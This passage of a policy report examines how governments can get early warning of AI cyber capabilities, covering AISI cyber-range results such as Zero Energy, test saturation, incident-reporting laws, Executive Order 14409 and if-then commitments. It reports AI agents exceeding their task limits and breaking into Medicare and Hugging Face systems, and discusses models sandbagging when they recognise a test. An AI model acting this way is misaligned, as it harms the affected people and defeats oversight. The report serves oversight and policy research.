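AISI's revision between November and February shortened the lead time by almost ten months. The waterworks in the earlier example needed fifteen months to prepare, or nine if ministers had agreed on the money and signed contracts beforehand. The fifteen-month plan would finish nine months early at the November rate, but about a month late at the February rate. It finishes in time only if the doubling time is at least five months, while the nine-month plan needs a doubling time of at least three.

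The arithmetic holds only if growth stays exponential and officials have chosen the right danger point. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, because the tasks test only some of the skills a real attack requires.

#### From small networks to Zero Energy

AISI also tests whether models can carry out complete attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In a range named The Last Ones, a model starts inside a small, undefended company network and has to complete 32 steps. No publicly released model had finished it before Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI later received a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. A government that tested each model only once, at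 its announcement, would have missed this improvement.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI did not plant any route through it. To succeed, a model had to recover a password credential for the research network's administrator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

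Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding a twelfth run that stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

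The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

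AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they might do better with larger budgets or better tools, but a defended network could still stop them. On the worked list, Zero Energy is a strong indication that a model can cross a network unaided. Whether a model can do so against human defenders is still unknown, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

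### How a test can mislead

AISI's difficulty with Mythos Preview is an example of saturation, in which models complete nearly every task and testers can no longer tell a strong model from a much stronger one. Without the token limit, success rates on AISI's tasks are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives another case. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may simply have been easier, or the model may have come across descriptions of them in training. An analyst looking only at the perfect score could not tell. A harder test keeps its value for longer. In a set of 226 challenges built around real systems, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*,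 so a future model still has room to show an improvement.

Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. They may allow it too few tokens, give it poor tools, or leave on safeguards that make it refuse. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its ranges and expects many models would do better with more. A criminal with a larger budget than the testers might therefore succeed with a model they had rated safe.

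A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos cite research in which large models deceived human overseers and hid their true objectives. A simulated network with no staff working on it should be fairly easy to recognise as a test. Testers can make the simulation more realistic and compare the results with the model's behaviour elsewhere, but they can't be sure they have seen its full ability.

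A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because poor tools or deliberate underperformance can make a dangerous model look harmless, but they can't help a weak model break into Zero Energy. Leaked answers or an unrealistic set-up can also make a high score misleading, but testers can investigate these problems by examining how the model reached its result.

The testing that produces these indicators can stop. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" during this pause. AISI was right to pause, but a warning system that depends on one testing team will have gaps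 like this, so a government needs a second source for its most important indicators.

### Signs outside the laboratory

Purchases of computing power can give the earliest warning, because a developer has to buy chips and build data centres before it trains a model. Generous and colleagues noted in late 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion computer, and that the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance were investing tens of billions a year. But these purchases are poor evidence of any particular danger, since the same chips could train a model for medicine or for hacking. Estimates based on them also miss improvements in method, as the old estimates of Soviet uranium did.

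Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rival projects may become less visible. Their institute, MIRI, wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and a halt would be very hard to enforce if developers could train powerful models with few chips.

Model theft is a more specific warning sign, because the thief gains a known model. Investigators can look for intruders in a developer's network or unusually large data transfers, but a successful thief may leave no trace. Barnett and Scher also want better protection for algorithmic secrets, the methods developers use to build their models. A rival that stole these would have to train its own model, which takes longer than copying the weights but leaves no copied model for investigators to trace.

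Incidents are better evidence of danger than test scores, but they come late. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting system that would alert governments sooner. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. The case might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled non-expert find and exploit software flaws. The developer would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakened one of these claims. It would also have to report near misses, as operators already do in aviation and nuclear power.

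Reporting near misses would make a late indicator earlier, because officials could learn of a failed safeguard before anyone had exploited the failure to cause harm. But Ortega's proposal covers only systems already released to the public. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a company's test, so the proposal would not necessarily have covered it. The worked list has a similar gap, because it assumes that attackers must obtain a model before it attacks anyone, while the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were already running at OpenAI.

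Analysts also have to interpret reports of real attacks carefully, because "AI-assisted" can mean that a model wrote one email or that it ran most of the operation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Without the technical records, an analyst cannot classify these attacks as autonomous.

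### Foreign and secret models

British and American officials test some foreign models directly. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, according to TechInformed. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

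Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated network, but the network had a planted route and no defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work, and suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, might explain the uneven results. The institutes could run only a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted. They had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the assessment compares skill fairly, but it does not show how the models would compare for an ordinary user, whom those safeguards might stop.

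The AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. The gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to remove.

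GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one of similar skill would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI published the Zero Energy result in December, so outsiders who first learned of Astra's ability from it would have one to four months to prepare. Grabo advised analysts to file each item under the date the event happened, not the date they heard about it. Anyone who counted from December instead of September would expect the open model three months too late.

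These tests cover only models that a foreign developer has released. Generous and colleagues point out that any country would try to keep a strategic breakthrough secret, so a lack of public news doesn't mean that none has happened. For most of the past 80 years, the United States often made such breakthroughs first, and its own research gave a fair idea of what others could do. Generous and colleagues doubt that this is still true, because AI agents can explore approaches that no American scientist has considered. Officials then have to rely on spies, intercepted messages, and tracking purchases and the movements of researchers. It is usually easier to learn from these sources that a programme exists than to learn what its models can do.

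### Watching the technical environment

Generous and colleagues argue that a government should pay more attention to changes in the technical environment and less to guesses about specific threats. Officials can often warn about a class of threats without knowing how to build any of them. A long list of separate dangers can also give the false impression that dealing with each one would make the country safe.

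AI has sharply increased the pace of some research. The AI weather model FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, faster hardware alone would not have produced that gain until 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. Similar physics simulations and materials research support weapons design, so an analyst who noticed such jumps could warn that some military advances might come early, even without knowing which ones.

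They apply the same reasoning to the cost of failure. Half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At that price, a government or criminal group can afford to fail almost every time. A fall in the cost of each attempt is therefore itself an indicator. In one small example, the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168.

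The argument is sound but limited, because a waterworks can't decide whether to fit manual overrides, or a hospital whether to stock antidotes, from a general warning alone. In the actuaries' terms, changes in the technical environment are timely but not very diagnostic. They justify early, cheap preparation that would help against many threats, but officials need specific evidence as well to justify expensive measures against one threat.

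### What an alarm is worth

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test detects it in 90 per cent of the models that have it. The test also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the models that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. Of the 950 harmless ones it flags 95. That makes 140 alarms, of which only 45 are real:

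P(dangerous | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

About two alarms in three are false, but the test is still useful because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.6 per cent. If a second test with the same error rates were run on the 140 flagged models, the probability would rise to about 81 per cent for those it flagged again. That figure holds only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both teams use the same weak tools or the same leaked questions, the second result adds much less information.

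A minister told that an alarm has a 32 per cent chance of being correct might dismiss it as probably wrong, or might close down a company because of it. The proportionate response depends on how much harm would come from ignoring a real warning or acting on a false one, and governments can decide in advance how to respond by setting thresholds.

The 5 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. If the true share were 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of alarms would be real, and if it were 20 per cent, about 69 per cent would be. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, describe the same difficulty in forecasting wars and coups, which are too rare and too poorly recorded to give reliable rates. They found no AI system that could consistently predict such events, though they thought AI could help analysts track indicators. A future AI capability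 has no past rate, so officials have to choose a starting probability by judgement and see how much the share of real alarms changes when they vary it.

### What forecasts add

Forecasts are one way to choose that starting probability. They also give a date to plan around to officials, who can later check a written forecast to see how wrong it was.

AISI underestimated AI progress in 2026, even though its forecasters had better access to models than almost anyone outside the companies. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend that AISI had estimated in February. The institute kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. It also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the range, and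 the institute's chief executive said he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

These errors all run in the same direction, so planners have some reason to prepare for dates earlier than the official forecast, but they should not treat that as a rule. AISI's misses concern one field over about a year, and American forecasters went from underrating the Soviet bomb programme to overrating it within months of being surprised in 1949. A range of dates is safer than a single corrected date, especially if the range includes dissenting views. Grabo found that a minority of analysts had often made the best judgements in past crises, and that when more people were involved, they tended to weaken the judgement to reach agreement.

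A warning that gets the date wrong has not necessarily failed. Ikani (2025) objects in *Beyond the Binary* to sorting warnings into simple successes and failures. AISI was wrong about how long Zero Energy would last, but building it showed the institute what the new models could do, and the NCSC gave British organisations advice on the same day.

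## How governments learn what AI developers know

Employees of the company that trained an AI model are usually the first to see its new capabilities. They watch the training run, score the internal tests and read the logs when an agent behaves unexpectedly, often before any outsider has access. A government that wants early warning depends on what these employees notice, what their company shares, and how quickly the company shares it.

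According to CSET, policymakers need to know how a company intends its models to behave, how closely the models follow that intent, what they can do, and how the company is preparing for national security risks. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, CNAS (2026) warned that officials and the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, while an incident report formally notifies a designated authority that a particular event has happened.

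### Two late notices

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 illustrate how late news of an incident can arrive. On 18 June an agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The company took 44 to 74 days to learn of the intrusion and another 10 to 40 to tell the government, depending on the date in August when it found out. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) presents this case and the Hugging Face intrusion as a glimpse of what such agents could mean for essential government services.

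The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The Office of Rep. Lieu's August article *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says the agents went unchecked for four days.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to disclose the attack publicly. For the next four days, anyone relying on public information could not tell who was behind it, and so would not have known whom to order to shut the agents down. A plan for such a case needs a quick way to ask every large developer whether its agents are responsible, and defences that work no matter who the attacker is.

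The Medicare case is worse for planners because a plan that starts when the company calls would have started twelve weeks late. In the waterworks example, the faster plan finished with three months to spare, and a twelve-week delay would use up nearly all of that margin. Owners of sensitive systems therefore have to be able to find an intrusion in their own records.

Governments have several channels for getting information sooner, and each has different gaps.

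| Channel | What it passes on | To whom | How soon | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | What a model can do | AI institutes | Usually before release | Models and versions the company does not offer |
| Classified assessment | A model's hacking skill | US security agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Any model, since taking part is voluntary |
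| Embedded evaluators | Daily work inside the company | Depends on their terms | Potentially the same day | Whatever their terms put off limits |
| Legal reporting duties | Incidents that fit a definition | A state office or the EU | Days after discovery | Near misses, and incidents nobody has found |
| Whistleblowers | Risks the company has not disclosed | Officials the law names | When an employee decides to speak | Whatever that employee cannot see |
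| Weekly meetings (proposed) | Incidents, near misses, new AI capabilities | One senior White House official | Within a week | Whatever a company does not bring |

### Testing before release

The British and American institutes test models with the developers' consent. Some American tests use knowledge that no company has. According to CSET, the US testing centre and the national laboratories have worked on tests that use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company can learn from such tests that its model has worked out secret information that its own staff could not recognise as secret.

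The developer still decides which version to hand over and when. A test just before release also comes too late for incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

The results may not be shared widely either. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US centre had stopped publishing its research (N+ ran the story as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*). Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Either could be true, but meanwhile other agencies, companies and allies that relied on the published reports have lost a source of warning.

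### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (Easterly, 2026) recounts that he had been due to sign a similar order nearly two weeks earlier but dropped it hours before the event, worried that it would hold companies back. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some in the industry wanted 14 days.

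The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

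The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

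The period lasts at most 30 days, so a company that offered two days would be within the terms. It ends when trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later. News reports often describe this, slightly inaccurately, as a 30-day review before public release. The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

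Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies had met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September.

#### Who checks the NSA

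*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA helps write the test and its director then decides which models pass. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly lists a harmless model, the developer loses time for nothing, and if it misses a dangerous one, the model is released without safeguards it needs. Developers may also see little reason to take part in a test they cannot examine. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that the order provides for giving them their results only "as appropriate".

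Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to run the tests, while the NSA's director keeps the final decision. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu roughly estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million annually after that.

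The proposal would make the testers independent of the companies but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund the centres and assign their tasks. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be an improvement. The proposed funding is several times the budget of the existing US testing centre. Liu rejects that centre because it has too few staff to finish evaluations within 30 days, a problem a larger budget would solve, and because the order keeps authority with the security agencies.

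Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access is a commercial advantage, and officials could give it to firms they already know. She wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a firm does for critical infrastructure, how well it can protect a model, and whether it keeps records of the model's use. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the framework itself also favors established companies, because large companies have read it while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

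#### The case for secrecy

The order's supporters reply that it was never meant to certify models as safe. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as giving the government an "early look" without a licensing regime. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody yet knows how to declare a model safe, so there is little to keep secret. On this view, the framework is useful because it gives the government a head start on new hacking skills, which it would want to keep private anyway.

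Test questions are worth keeping secret because a test loses its value once developers can train on the answers, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold for a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US government has for decades published the encryption strength or processor performance at which its export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes an equivalent public threshold for AI, so that developers know when to expect a review.

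De Mooy also doubts that companies' cooperation has been "voluntary". In the eight weeks after Trump signed the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. She suspects that companies comply because refusing would be worse for them. If so, the government may get more information than the wording of Trump's order suggests, but only while that pressure lasts.

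### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can watch a model while it is in development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for independent evaluators of this kind. Ortega describes a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

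Unlike those inspectors, an AI company's evaluators may not work for the regulator. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. An auditor hired by a company reports to the company first, and officials learn the findings only if the contract or a law allows it.

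If on-site evaluators can read the agents' logs, they could shorten the first part of the Medicare delay, the weeks when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

### Legal duties to report

Three laws make some reporting compulsory.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Since 1 January 2026 |
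| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model's provider | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authorities | Usually 15 days at most | Postponed |

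California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers defines "without undue delay" as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for most other harm.

The postponed EU duties cover AI used for purposes such as hiring or in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty on the most capable general models has a separate legal basis and still applies, so the delay matters less for frontier developers than headlines might suggest.

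All of these duties depend on how the law defines an incident. California's definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and it covers catastrophic harm once it has happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusions at Medicare and Hugging Face might fit that category, but a company's lawyers could argue that they don't. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These may be more useful as warnings because they arrive before anything has gone wrong.

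A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long discovery takes. If OpenAI had been under a 24-hour rule in the Medicare case, its notice would have come 9 to 39 days sooner, but still at least 45 days after the intrusion. Under a 15-day rule, its notice on 10 September would have been on time if the company had discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August. A report under California's law goes to an office in California, which would then have to tell Australia.

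The United States has no equivalent federal duty for AI developers. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement is not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule needed to put it into effect was still under White House review in November 2026. Companies had complained about cost, vague definitions and overlap with other rules. The duty would apply to the organisation that was attacked, although an AI developer may also know about the attack because the attacker used its model.

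For now, US federal agencies ask AI developers to report incidents voluntarily. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, lists notifying the government as one of ten voluntary practices. Under this guidance, according to The Vanguard USA, developers should share details of control incidents and near misses with the US testing centre and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Near misses are events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming incidents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

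Control incidents exclude anything an attacker tricked the agent into doing, so a company may not know in the first hours whether an event counts as one. A government would want to hear about the event either way.

### A regime modelled on nuclear power and aviation

Under Ortega's proposed 24-hour reporting rule, which is based on the claims in a developer's national security case, a government agency could coordinate an emergency response after a report. It could later examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

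Each part has a precedent in another field. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires notice of incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024, a Connecticut nuclear utility had to report that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although the reactor was in no danger. Laboratories working on genetic engineering must report an escaped organism within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents to investigators immediately. On 11 September 2001, American officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center.

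The comparison is weaker where AI lacks the engineering knowledge these industries have. A nuclear operator has a list of safety systems and must report if one starts up or fails, whereas an AI company would write its own list of claims. Ortega admits that this rewards a company for claiming as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review the claims before release. He leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be, how hard a company must look for incidents, and who reports for an open-weight model once other people are running it.

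Companies will object to the burden. Within 24 hours they may know little more than that something went wrong, and a broad duty could flood the agency with trivial reports. The nuclear rules address this by allowing a short first notice, with details to follow, and Ortega would do the same with a 24-hour telephone line and a short form. That seems a small burden for the few companies that build frontier models. The power to order changes is more intrusive, since a mistaken order would affect the whole industry.

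An AI agency may also be slow. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led to new fire rules in 1980. If the agency took five years to respond, the models it was regulating would no longer be in use.

A regulator can also come to serve the companies it regulates, especially when they employ most of the experts. Secrecy makes this harder to detect, but publishing every report would expose weaknesses before anyone had fixed them and give companies a reason to report less. CSET suggests that one government body receive the sensitive reports and pass them to the agencies that need them, and it warns that too much official secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. A delayed public summary would reduce both problems, though outsiders would get the information late.

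### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell governments what their company would prefer not to disclose. CSET wants them to have a secure way to tell a government body when their company breaks its safety commitments or threatens national security. It also wants them to be protected from retaliation and perhaps rewarded. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

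California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer outside that group who noticed something odd in the logs would have less protection. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports. Tips are a poor way to learn of a fast-moving incident, because people usually hesitate before risking their careers. They are better suited to slow problems, such as a company that has stopped running tests it promised.

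### A weekly council on AI risks

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, published in the Oman Observer on 25 August 2026, proposes bringing all these signals together. It has no byline, but the writer led CISA from 2021 to 2025, so it is probably by Jen Easterly. It compares the summer's incidents with the scattered warnings before the attacks of September 2001, which officials had but nobody put together.

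Every week, technical leaders from the frontier AI laboratories would meet senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly found AI capabilities, including what spies had learned about Chinese models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. A classified assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence and the next steps. It would go to one senior White House official, who would have the authority to order more tests, call an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law.

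The Allies at Ypres in 1915 had no official with that job. A weekly meeting with every large developer could also have helped after Hugging Face's announcement, because somebody could have asked whose agents they were.

But the council relies on companies to volunteer bad news in front of their competitors, and it can only discuss what they already know, so it would have heard nothing about Medicare before August. Its members would also help write the government's view of their own products. Easterly's model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which she set up at CISA to bring companies and officials together. Liu cites the same body as a warning, because it never published criteria for membership and its first members were mostly large technology firms. CISA's own advisers told it to be clearer about how to join.

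Asking for the most dangerous plausible story every week will also produce many false alarms, and Easterly accepts that not every warning deserves drastic action. Without thresholds set in advance, companies and officials would soon learn to ignore the assessments.

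## Thresholds that turn a warning into a decision

The officers who received General Ferry's warning of a gas attack in April 1915 had no orders for such a case, and the easiest course was to wait. An official who reads that a model has doubled its score on a hacking test is in a similar position. Acting costs money and may look foolish if the danger never comes, while waiting has no downside that week.

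Officials can make most of these decisions beforehand, when no budget or release date depends on them. They agree that if a model can do a certain thing, a named person will take a specific action by a set deadline.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the best-known form of such agreements: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work until they are. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, and the news site Transformer names METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government as pioneers of the idea alongside him.

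Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

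Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because volunteers would have to make one. Testers use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from having that ability, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests show a model is getting close.

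This form can suit people who disagree about timing, because safeguards are required only once such a model arrives, and testing is almost the only expense until then. But a government also needs to put someone in charge and set a deadline. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that a state has to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a model crosses the threshold.

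#### What has happened since 2024

When Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six AI capabilities that might serve as triggers, three companies had published fairly detailed policies of this kind. By November 2025, at least twelve had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Those estimates could give governments some lead time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published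 a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Companies still choose most of the thresholds themselves.

The voluntary promises have weakened. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, had suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for this situation. A company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. But the public would most want a pause when the race is close, so a government plan should not depend on companies pausing voluntarily.

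### The cost-loss rule

A threshold also needs a level: how likely must harm be before preparing is worth the money? Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such choices. Preparing costs an amount C for certain. Not preparing costs the avoidable loss L with probability p, or pL on average. Preparing is therefore cheaper when C < pL, which means

p > C / L.

Suppose manual overrides for the waterworks cost 50 million and would prevent a loss of 5 billion in an attack. The government should pay for them if the chance of an attack is greater than 1 per cent, which is the cost divided by the loss, even though it will probably never need them.

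An alarm can change the right decision even when it is probably false. In the earlier testing example, an alarm raised the probability that a model was dangerous from 5 to 32 per cent. Suppose that one dangerous model in twenty leads to an attack on the waterworks. The chance of an attack was then 0.25 per cent before the test, which is too low to justify the overrides, and 1.6 per cent after the alarm, which is high enough.

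#### Where the rule breaks

Experts may disagree about the probability of an attack. If one puts it at 0.2 per cent and another at 5 per cent, the average loss is 10 million by the first estimate and 250 million by the second, so the rule leads to opposite decisions. The rule still narrows the disagreement, because the experts only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 1 per cent. If they can't, planners need other methods.

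Splitting the estimate into parts can also help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm from each kind of attack as

number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

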